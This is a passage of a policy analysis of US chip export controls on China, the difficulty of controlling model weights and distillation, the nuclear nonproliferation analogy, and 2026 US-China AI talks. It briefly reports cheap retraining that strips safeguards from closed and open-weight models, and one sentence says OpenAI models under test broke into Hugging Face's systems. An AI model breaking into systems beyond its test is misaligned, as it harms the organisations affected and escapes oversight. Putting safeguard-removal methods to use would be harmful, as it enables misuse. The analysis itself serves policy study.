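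Refused and cancelled deals are better evidence than any model that the controls keep chips from China. ChinaTalk reports that ByteDance and Alibaba applied to buy 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that BIS returned every application without acting on it. Those chips would have roughly doubled the compute that China rents. In early November the American company Oracle reportedly cancelled a lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after US officials raised concerns. Since the rule, TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea have begun pausing shipments of chips to some Chinese customers. Both manufacturers depend on American technology and customers, which is enough to explain their caution whether or not they think the rule is fair.

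### Can Chinese chips fill the gap?

If Chinese factories could replace the missing chips, the controls would mainly reduce Nvidia's sales. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China helps their Chinese competitors. Investors seemed to agree on 17 November, when shares in SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, rose by as much as 9%.

Chinese chip output is growing. SMIC's monthly capacity rose from the equivalent of 1.02 million eight-inch wafers to 1.12 million in the year to September, according to Global Times, but this counts chips of every kind, including simple ones for cars and appliances. Huawei, which designs China's leading AI chips, now plans to release its next training chip in early 2027, three quarters earlier than planned. Chinese processors can already run many finished models, which is easier than training new ones.

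American companies still far outproduce Huawei in advanced chips. IFP estimates that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, against about 6.9 million from American companies. Feith cites these figures in an article for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, and adds that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. Epoch finds a somewhat smaller gap, puting Huawei's output at just under 4% of the computing power that Nvidia ships worldwide.

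Memory is the main bottleneck. CXMT, a Chinese manufacturer, has begun making a type of high-speed memory that South Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable (Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*). China also lacks the most advanced machines for printing circuits. One Chinese analyst told Global Times that the gap between the best American and Chinese models "could persist for quite some time".

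So far the gap between American and Chinese models has been much smaller than the gap in chips. ServerNews, summarising IFP's work, reports that the United States has about 16 times as much training compute as China, but that the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. Efficient engineering, distillation (training one model on another's outputs) and the rentals that the new rule restricts may each explain part of this.

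Chinese companies expect the rule to hurt them. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said it "sets everyone back in China" (The Indian Express, *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*). A person familiar with Moonshot, a smaller developer, said the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all overseas compute (Lin 2026, *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*). Another developer, Zhipu, missed its planned November release. The rule can hardly have caused that delay by itself, since it took effect late that month and gives existing providers 90 days.

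The evidence suggests a large compute gap that will last at least through 2027, but it is much less certain how much of the gap the controls caused. Nvidia was well ahead of Huawei before 2022, and China had wanted its own chip industry for years. The Institute for Progress expects Beijing to keep up demand for Chinese chips through purchasing rules whatever Washington does. The H200s stranded in Hong Kong support this, because China was turning away foreign chips it could legally have had.

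### Minerals and counter-sanctions law

China can respond with export controls of its own. It produces nearly all the world's gallium and most of the world's germanium, which chipmakers and defence companies need. It also refines most rare earths, which are used in powerful magnets. On 3 December 2024, the day after a new round of American chip controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

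The exchange in late 2025 showed how much leverage this gives. In September the United States extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half-owned by listed ones. In October China announced controls on rare earths that covered some foreign-made goods containing as little as 0.1% of Chinese material by value, the kind of long-arm jurisdiction it condemns. Trump and Xi then agreed a truce in Busan, South Korea, under which each side suspended its new rule for a year. China also suspended its ban on the three minerals until 27 November 2026.

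Analysts described an unwritten bargain in which China kept supplying minerals and the United States held off on new technology controls. Beijing saw the chip rule of 16 November as breaking that bargain, while American officials said it closed loopholes in old controls. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, but also asked for talks, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. China had used its minerals to win a concession in 2025, but this leverage did not prevent the new rule. Interrupting supply again would give buyers another reason to pay for mines and refineries elsewhere. On 17 November Trump was already promoting mineral deals with India, Australia and Japan.

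China has also made it risky for companies to obey American controls. The commerce ministry issued rules in January 2021 that let it forbid compliance with a foreign law that improperly stops Chinese companies from dealing with a third country. A law passed that June prohibits anyone from carrying out discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese citizens or organisations, and lets the victims sue in Chinese courts. In May 2025 the ministry warned that companies that enforced American guidance against using Huawei's AI chips could be breaking this law.

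A Malaysian data centre that drops a Chinese customer to comply with BIS rules could therefore face a lawsuit in China. The threat is serious for a company with staff or property there. A company that has neither but needs Nvidia's chips would be hurt more by losing its American supplier, so most such companies will probably comply with BIS and describe the decision as commercial.

### Profit, strategy or resentment

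Most of the known evasion seems to be commercial. Chips that Chinese companies want and can't lawfully buy are worth more in China than elsewhere, and middlemen of several nationalities have tried to profit from the difference. US officials have investigated for more than two years whether Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips, diverted some to China. They blacklisted it in November 2026. For a middleman, B in the earlier inequality is a profit margin and L is probably close to zero. The chance of punishment has also been low. If Epoch's median estimate is right, fewer than half the smuggled chips were publicly known by the end of 2025.

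Chinese AI companies also base their choices on cost and availability. They rented chips abroad while that appeared to be lawful, and ByteDance and Alibaba applied for American licences to buy over a million chips. A company that rejected American authority on principle would have little reason to ask for its permission. Researchers have found numerical traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Washington does not allow to be sold to China, in six leading models from four Chinese developers. Those companies could have obtained Blackwells only by renting or smuggling them, so the traces don't prove that anyone broke the law, but they do show that demand has moved to the chips that the controls withhold.

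Beijing's motives are harder to separate. It gains from every chip that gets past the American controls, so it would have no interest in helping to enforce them even if it thought them fair. Its anger may have made it more determined to replace American chips, but fear of being cut off would alone have had the same effect.

The United States licensed sales of the H200 to China, but China restricted its import. If Chinese companies are now smuggling H200s past Chinese customs, that points to commercial interest, since resentment of American rules can't be the reason.

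## Why model weights are harder to control than chips

A smuggler has to move each chip across a border, but the weights of an AI model, the numbers it learned in training, are a computer file. Anyone with the file and enough suitable chips can run the model. Copying the file costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place. Once a developer publishes the file for download, as the makers of "open-weight" models do, nobody can recall the copies.

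In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu) released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. The model has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Stored at one byte each, a common format, they make a 320-gigabyte file. The table compares this file with a shipment of 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips, using approximate figures.

| | 1,000 H100 chips | Weights of GLM-5.3 |
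|---|---|---|
| Size | 125 servers weighing 16 tonnes | 320 GB, which fits on a pocket-sized drive |
| Cost of making another | About $30 million | Almost nothing |
| Moving it | Air freight and customs forms | 43 minutes over a one-gigabit connection |
| After a theft | The owner has 1,000 fewer chips | The owner still has the file and may not notice |

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the usual reasons for controlling chips rather than weights. Large training runs use enough power for others to detect them, suppliers can refuse to sell chips, and regulators can measure computing power. Weights offer no comparable means of control, since an inspector who finds one copy of a file cannot tell how many others exist. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, calls AI systems "trivially copyable" and expects small models that run on consumer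 hardware to be especially hard to detect.

Chip controls still limit what people can do with downloaded model weights. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so GLM-5.3 needs at least four to hold its weights and, in practice, a full server of eight to run. The 1,000 chips in the table could run about 125 copies. A country short of chips therefore can't use a downloaded model as widely as it would like, but a criminal may need only one rented server.

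### Controls on closed weights

The January 2025 rule that set quotas for chips also contained the first American export control on weights. It required a licence to export the weights of the largest closed models, trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with exceptions for companies from the United States and close allies. The rule did not cover published weights or closed models weaker than the best published one, so its scope would have shrunk each time somebody published a better model. The Trump administration abandoned this control along with the chip quotas in May 2025.

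The main requirements of the November 2026 rule concern chips and rented compute, as do the bills closest to passing. On 3 December, the last congressional leader whose consent was needed agreed to attach three of these bills, all dealing with chips or the machines that make them, to the annual defence package, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights last summer and decided against it.

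Protecting closed weights is therefore mostly the developers' job. Since May 2025 Anthropic has limited how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights of its most capable models, so that large files take longer to steal. At a hypothetical limit of one megabit a second, a file as large as GLM-5.3 would need 30 days to get out, and security staff might notice in that time.

Developers have also restricted who may use their strongest models. In April 2026 Anthropic judged its Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release because of its hacking ability. OpenAI and Anthropic now make organisations register before using the models that are best at exploiting security flaws. Either company can cut off a customer who misuses a model, but only because the customer never receives its weights.

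### Copying a model through its answers

Even if a model's weights are secure, a rival can copy much of what the model does through distillation. The rival sends the model a very large number of questions, saves the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones.

In July 2026 a senior White House official accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3 (Johnson, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, 2026). On 8 September the FBI and two other American security agencies made a broader charge against Chinese developers (The Korea Times, *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, 2026). Several leading Chinese companies deny that distillation explains their progress. It probably helped, but nobody outside the companies knows how much. Fable 5 had been public for only about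 six weeks when the White House official spoke, so distilling it could have contributed at most to the last stages of Kimi K3's training.

American developers who make this complaint can also be accused of double standards, because they trained their own models on enormous amounts of other people's writing, often without permission. Johnson notes that who owns the data in AI systems is a fraught question. Distillation is also an ordinary research technique that companies use to make smaller versions of their own models.

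Congress has found it hard to distinguish model theft from legitimate use. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act without objection (何, 2026, *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*). Critics object that the bill relies on breaches of a company's terms of service, private contracts that the company can rewrite. They would limit it to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. They also want the government to publish evidence for each name on the bill's proposed list of offenders. In mid-November, Hansen was still urging Congress to pass the bill (*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, 2026). A second bill, introduced on 22 October, would create only voluntary standards for detecting and preventing distillation (MeriTalk, *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*).

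Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that, by mid-October, the US executive branch had neither put a Chinese developer on its trade blacklist over distillation nor issued a comprehensive policy. Anthropic acted sooner. In October it stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which had been one way to extract a model's reasoning.

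### How far behind the published models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026 the gap was 93 days. The open-weight leader, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 on an index of general ability, a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached at the start of September. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

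The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better model. The average lag is therefore more informative, and Epoch AI put it at four months for the first part of 2026. Both figures understate the lag behind the best existing models, because developers keep some of those private.

The lag seems longer in hacking, the ability that worries governments most. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, released in June, and placed it four to seven months behind the closed models. It had placed earlier open-weight models six to ten months behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

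In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the CCP say it is no longer safe to assume a six-month lag in cybersecurity. They cite an American developer's finding that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which was then five months old. Five months is close to Barry's estimate, and the developer competes with Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3.

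Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that less rented compute and tighter defences against distillation could widen Chinese models' lag behind American ones to nine months. Even so, a policy of denying weights would delay the spread of a given ability by months, however well American companies guarded their files. Defenders can use those months to repair software, but the policy can't permanently keep the ability from other countries while Chinese companies go on publishing weights.

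American companies also want these models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that in August 2026, 60% of the American traffic through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per unit of text. The two House committees want to ban Chinese models from federal systems, but they concede that a user can rename a downloaded model and build it into other products, which makes its origin hard to trace.

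### Does restriction make things worse?

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restricting access to weights may undermine the safety it is meant to protect. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Very few countries can train advanced models. Only 30 host public cloud centres with AI chips, and about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance is in the United States.
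2. For most of the rest, downloading published weights is one of the few ways to have a model under their own control.
3. If governments restrict weights and offer no supervised alternative, demand moves to unapproved software, foreign clouds and suppliers outside Western rules.
4. Restriction also misses a basic weakness, because users can retrain closed models as well as published ones to ignore their safeguards.
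5. Restriction alone may therefore make the use of AI harder to see without making it correspondingly safer.

The claims about who has computing power are well supported, but the evidence that restriction pushes demand toward worse sources is thin. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, but that case doesn't involve model weights. He also cites a survey in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that employees were using banned public AI tools. This is weak evidence of what a government would do if it could not download a model. Restriction would reduce safety overall only if the use it displaces did more harm than the use it prevents, and Gomes doesn't show this.

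Researchers removed the safeguards of a closed OpenAI model by retraining it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents, through the company's own paid service. OpenAI can screen what customers submit and close their accounts, but a publisher can't do either once its model has been downloaded. Gomes proposes building the checks into the chips. Ansari cites an estimate that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, so governments can't yet choose them over restriction.

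Gomes accepts that limits on access can reduce real risks when a capability is extreme. His opponents base their argument on those cases. Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI says the industry "shouldn’t open-source dangerous capabilities", as quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. He argues that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can. Hackers who breached several South Korean banks this autumn reportedly used a Chinese open-source tool running on a DeepSeek model. Clem Delangue, head of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, replies that defenders need open models too. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself in July, when OpenAI models being tested broke into its systems.

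Papadatos's argument is stronger where a model can do severe harm, mainly because a developer who wrongly withholds a model can publish it later, whereas publication can't be undone. The benefit of withholding still depends on how soon somebody else publishes an equally capable model.

### The precedent of intrusion software

The nearest precedent for controlling weights through a supplier group is the control of spyware. In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, the group for conventional arms and dual-use technology, added an entry to its control list on "intrusion software", meaning programs that get past a device's defences to take data or control. Britain proposed the entry after reports that repressive governments were using European spyware against dissidents. It covered the technology for developing such programs and the products that create, deliver and command them, but not the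 programs themselves.

The European Union applied the entry from the end of 2014. The US Commerce Department published a draft rule in May 2015 and received more than 260 comments, many of them hostile. Security researchers often send one another working attack code to prove that a flaw exists, and they feared they would need a licence to send it to a colleague abroad. The department shelved the draft, and the United States asked the group to renegotiate. In December 2017 the members exempted reporting flaws and responding to attacks. The American rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the United States had agreed to the entry.

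The control seems to have had little effect on the spyware trade, because each government still decided which export licences to grant. Italy gave the spyware company Hacking Team a broad licence in 2015 and revoked it in 2016, after leaked files exposed its customers. Israel, whose export law draws on the Wassenaar list, let NSO Group sell its Pegasus spyware to governments that used it against journalists.

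An entry on weights would face a further obstacle, because Wassenaar does not control software "in the public domain", meaning software that anyone may obtain and pass on. Free attack tools stayed outside the 2013 entry for this reason, and weights published under a permissive licence, as GLM-5.3's were, would probably stay outside too. An entry limited to closed weights would need the consent of Russia, which has blocked other additions, and would not apply to China, which is not a member. Gomes draws a similar lesson from the failed American attempt to stop the spread of strong encryption in the 1990s.

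### Restraint by those who hold the weights

If governments can't deny model weights to others, the spread of those weights depends on whether the companies that hold them publish them. Z.ai showed some restraint in August 2026, when it said GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). It gave vetted security partners access during that time, then published the weights. By the House committees' estimate, anyone can now strip out the safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

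A two-week delay is a small sacrifice, and it also gave the model publicity. But Washington had little left to threaten Z.ai with, because it had already put the company on its trade blacklist in January 2025. In terms of the earlier worked example, C was already low, so any restraint had to come from the company's own interests or from L, its sense that it ought to hold back.

American policy gives Chinese developers little reason to feel such an obligation. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that several people in Washington told her the United States should widen its lead through export controls and measures against distillation so that it could then slow down. None could say how large a lead would be enough. A Chinese company could reasonably conclude that it is being asked to hold back indefinitely. Congress is also advancing a bill to promote American open-weight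 models while publicising the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). A rule against publishing any model above a certain level of danger, whoever made it, would be easier to defend.

Chinese companies may stop publishing model weights, but commercial or security interests would be a likelier reason than respect for an American rule. Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, and some new Chinese licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

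Restraint also has to be nearly universal to work. If five developers have models with the same dangerous ability, and each independently has a 90% chance of withholding its weights, the chance that all five do so is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 59%. With ten developers, it falls to 35%.

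## Whether the nuclear findings carry over to AI

Nearly all states without nuclear weapons have kept their promise not to build them, although many think the rules are unfair. Controls on AI might achieve similar compliance if AI resembles nuclear technology in the ways that made nuclear compliance possible. Many writers on AI governance draw on nuclear history, but for different purposes.

### How researchers use the comparison

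Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for works in English, then followed up their references. She excluded works that made no recommendations or did not examine a nuclear case or theory in enough detail. The included works cover the early history of the bomb, strategy between rival powers, international institutions and domestic safety rules.

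Hatz found that comparing AI to nuclear weapons can help even writers who don't want to copy nuclear policy. Some borrow concepts such as deterrence, and some look for mistakes to avoid. Others cite the bold proposals of the 1940s to argue that an equally bold proposal for AI deserves consideration. These uses don't require AI to closely resemble nuclear weapons.

The comparison is weakest when writers try to apply a whole nuclear institution to AI. Critics of an "IAEA for AI" point out that software is hard to monitor, that AI develops faster than institutions do, and that private companies lead the work. They add that governments do not share a view of AI's dangers as they did of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

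Using the nuclear case to predict whether states will obey AI rules requires the two cases to be alike, so it demands more of the comparison than the uses Hatz defends. Her sample can't show how often such predictions mislead, because people who think the comparison is worthless rarely write the kind of work she included.

In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. Hatz reports the view of Boudreaux and colleagues that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They think the NPT became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to limit the spread of the bomb. The NPT was unfair to many other states, but it put the Soviet Union among the privileged ones. An unequal rule for AI might likewise survive the resentment of weak states,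 but probably not that of a great power.

### Seven features compared

Suppliers and enforcers need an objecting state's consent only where they can't get compliance by withholding goods or threatening penalties. The table shows how seven features affect that need.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI | Need for consent, compared with the nuclear case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Enriched uranium or plutonium, which lasts for decades | Leading chips, which date within a few years | Lower for the newest abilities, higher for older ones |
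| Ease of detection | Plants can be hidden but leave physical traces | Large data centres are visible, but their work is not | Higher |
| Civilian value | Mainly electricity and medicine | Most of the economy | Higher |
| Number of suppliers | Several for each controlled item | Very few at many steps | Lower |
| Rival's own production | Both superpowers had the bomb before the treaty | China is behind in chips but has strong models | Lower for most states, higher for China |
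| Agreement on the danger | Broad | Disputed | Higher |
| Benefit for abstaining | Reactors, fuel and neighbours' restraint | Chips and computing services | Lower, while no rival supplier offers the same |

Chip suppliers have unusually strong leverage over buyers. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Many steps in making the best AI chips each depend on only one to three companies, in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Stockpiling doesn't help buyers for long, because each new generation of chips soon makes the last one uncompetitive. Miller's finding that the threat of sanctions restrains countries that depend on the United States should therefore carry over well to countries such as Malaysia.

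Denying chips becomes less effective over time, however. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) notes that better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. If the requirement fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 3,700 in three years, which many more buyers could obtain. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb has not fallen nearly as fast.

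Outsiders can detect a large data centre by its power use and heat, but they can't tell what its chips are computing. According to Ansari, software that classifies computing jobs has identified AI training with 95% accuracy when the operator cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. Even 95% may be too low. If 100 of 10,000 jobs are AI training and the software classifies 95% of each kind correctly, it will flag 95 real cases and 495 false ones. Inspectors would need the host's help to tell them apart. Nuclear inspectors also need the host's permission to enter a plant, but a swab can pick up enriched uranium years later, whereas a finished computation may leave no evidence except records that the operator controls.

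States would lose much more by abstaining from AI than from nuclear enrichment, because AI has more civilian value. A country can give up enrichment and lose little by buying its reactor fuel abroad, as the United Arab Emirates has done, but one that gave up advanced chips would forgo a technology useful in most industries. The NPT's good record is partly due to states like Fiji that never wanted a bomb, and few states would be equally indifferent to AI. Compliance by states that want AI would be better evidence that a rule worked, but harder to obtain.

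Disagreement about how dangerous AI is also makes states less willing to comply. Many unarmed states accepted the NPT because they feared a neighbour's bomb, so part of what they gained was other members' restraint. A government that sees AI mainly as a source of growth gains no such benefit when its neighbours hold back. If fewer states comply willingly, the great powers have to persuade or pay more of them, since on Coe and Vaynman's account they can coerce only a few.

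Suppliers of AI have a great deal to offer, since they can promise chips or computing time and renew the promise with each generation. But the benefit is harder to separate from the danger than it was for nuclear suppliers. They could do this fairly well, because a reactor running on imported fuel does not give its owner an enrichment plant, whereas the same AI chip can run a hospital's model or one that writes attack code. Suppliers would keep more control if they sold computing time from data centres in their own countries, but buyers would have to trust that the service would continue, and Washington has reversed or rewritten its main chip rules several times since January 2025. Brazil sought its own enrichment after the United States tightened its supply of nuclear fuel.

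China is the hardest case in almost every respect. The NPT let both superpowers keep their nuclear weapons, but American chip controls target one of the world's two leading AI powers. China can also help other countries avoid depending on American suppliers. Its consent therefore matters more to AI controls than any non-aligned state's consent mattered to the NPT.

### Who would hold what

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes letting the great powers keep advanced AI while denying it to "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and "small pariah states". Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang now leads Meta's AI work. They want governments to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence identifying each chip and its recipient, officials would inspect data centres, and a chip taken across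 a border without authorisation could switch itself off. They also propose an international ban on publishing the weights of models with expert-level virology skills.

Under Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell large quantities of the best chips only to countries that an international AI agency had found to be regulating their developers properly. Makers and large buyers would first give each chip an identity number and record its transfers in a registry. Random audits of the records would come later, followed by security features in the chips.

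Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop anyone, anywhere, from training a model with more than an agreed amount of compute. They would enforce this limit through production quotas, a global chip registry and tamper-proof counters that halt a chip when it reaches its allowance.

These plans divide the world in different ways. The *Superintelligence Strategy* comes closest to the NPT, but it sets no test for what makes a state a pariah. The NPT's cut-off date, though arbitrary, is stated openly in the treaty. If Washington drew up a list of pariahs, it would invite complaints of selective enforcement from the start.

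Belfield's test is fairer in form, because a country could move into the permitted class by changing its laws. Brazil and Argentina accepted strict inspection when it applied equally to both, which suggests a conduct test would meet less resistance than a fixed list. But Belfield expects American allies to run the agency, probably without China. He also proposes that the United States and its allies carry out the largest training runs in a joint project. A country could then pass every inspection and still have no part in building the most capable models. Belfield acknowledges that his agreement could attract the same criticism as the NPT, and that the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent it.

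A universal limit on training compute would formally put all states under the same rule, as the treaty banning chemical weapons does. In practice, it would favour whoever had already passed the limit, unless it also covered existing models. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that proposals often cite 10<sup>25</sup> operations as an initial ceiling. Belfield estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took twice that. Developers in most countries have never trained a model with that much compute, so they would give up the ambition to do so while American and Chinese companies kept the models they already had.

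The AI proposals would treat excluded states very differently. The *Superintelligence Strategy* relies on denial alone and would give pariah states nothing. The Secure Chips Agreement offers chips to countries that qualify, and Belfield presents this as a way for China to regain access that American controls had cut off. That offer has lost some of its value since Washington began licensing H200s to China without requiring the kind of inspection the agreement would. A compute limit would mainly offer protection from dangerous models, which would persuade only governments that believe in the danger.

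### Enforcement against a major power

None of the three plans has a reliable way to make China comply. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect great powers to obey a treaty. They rely on "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each power doesn't seek dominance because it expects rivals to sabotage the attempt, by hacking or ultimately by bombing data centres. They think China would help keep chips from terrorists for the same reason Washington wanted Russia to guard its uranium, since neither country gains if a third party gets dangerous capabilities.

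That argument is reasonable for terrorists but less so for chips. One of the plan's examples of smuggling is a facility in Singapore that reroutes chips to China, so Beijing would be helping to run controls that also worked against its own companies. Attacks on data centres could also leave inspectors seeing less, as bombing did in Iraq and Iran.

The only penalty in Belfield's agreement is the loss of chips, and that penalty would weaken as Chinese factories improved. A compute limit would need more intrusive checks. A thousand H100s, each performing about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second (40% of peak speed for the 16-bit arithmetic common in training), would reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about 290 days. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor clusters costing perhaps $30 million, in every country that had them. Counters inside the chips could reduce this work, but China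 could leave them out of chips it made itself. Ansari finds that the devices most needed to verify a treaty are the least developed, and that the period in which a few manufacturers could be made to install them is getting shorter.

### China's proposals and the demand for access

China's proposals for AI governance are based on equal rights. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China says that every country may develop and use AI, whatever its size, strength or social system, and opposes exclusive groups and the use of technological monopolies to hold others back. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. The United States supported the resolution, which passed without a vote. A year later China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai. At a conference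 there in July 2026, it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the developing world, according to Asia Times (2026).

This programme addresses the main complaints about the supplier groups, and it also serves China's interests. It lets China condemn the American chip controls in general terms and win customers for Chinese technology. China has export controls of its own, so its objection to technological barriers is selective. Countries that accept the proposals also have to do little, because the proposals do not ban any kind of model or create inspections. Their popularity therefore doesn't show that governments would obey a fair rule that required sacrifices.

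Developing countries have complained mostly about exclusion. In 2024 an advisory body to the UN Secretary-General counted seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries belonged to none of them. It recommended a global fund to give poorer countries access to computing power, data and models. Requests for such access resemble the claim to peaceful nuclear technology in Article IV of the NPT, but the countries making them want the controlled technology itself. Egypt could object to Israel's bomb while agreeing not to build one, but a country that objects to unequal access to AI is less likely to be satisfied by a promise that the leading powers will also hold back.

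The United States has shown little interest in negotiating such a system. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI" is short for "super intelligence") quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. The United States and China have made more progress by talking to each other.

### The talks of 2026

The United States and China held their first formal dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi agreed to a new intergovernmental dialogue in Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that officials held the first session in September as part of a round of trade talks.

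During Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two sides agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The dialogue is meant "to exchange views on risks and benefits", according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) describes the dialogue and the channel in almost the same terms, which suggests that the two governments had agreed on the wording. Neither account mentions any limit on AI development. Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open up US technology to China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

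On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described a more practical agenda. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), the channel would let each side warn the other promptly about serious incidents, and he expected the two countries to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. Six days later, the US government announced the rule on rented chips.

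Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese readout, reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* notes that the readout did not mention chips.

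Bessent went further the next day, saying the presidents had agreed that nobody should launch a major military operation without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA found no such agreement in any written statement from the meeting. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither government has explained how it would work. The reported agreement covers more than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but other governments have only an American official's description of it and no text against which to judge either side's conduct.

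None of these commitments restricts what other countries may have. They are closer to the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow than to the NPT, which the two governments opened for signature in 1968. Even an agreement about third countries might not lead to joint enforcement. The September fact sheet also says Trump and Xi agreed that Iran can never have a nuclear weapon, yet China had vetoed the renewal of the UN panel monitoring sanctions on Iran a week before they met.

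### Could two rivals restrain everyone else?

China and the United States both have some reason to try. A paper from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, warns that AI could give small groups biological capabilities once restricted to advanced state laboratories, and says that neither country would benefit from this. Hendrycks and colleagues make the same argument from the American side.

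Whether a shared fear is enough depends on how strong it is. Suppose two governments each decide whether to let their companies publish a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. If only one allows it, that country gains influence and customers worth 3, and if both do, each gains 1. Either way, the danger harms each country by 4. These numbers are invented, and the table shows the result for one government.

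| | Rival withholds | Rival publishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Government withholds** | 0 | −4 |
| **Government publishes** | 3 − 4 = −1 | 1 − 4 = −3 |

Each government does best to match what it expects the other to do, whether that is withholding or publishing. An agreement to withhold could therefore hold even if neither side trusts the other's values or thinks the terms fair. But if the governments put the danger at only 2, each does better to publish whatever the other does. Both would then publish and get −1, although both would have preferred the 0 they would get if both withheld.

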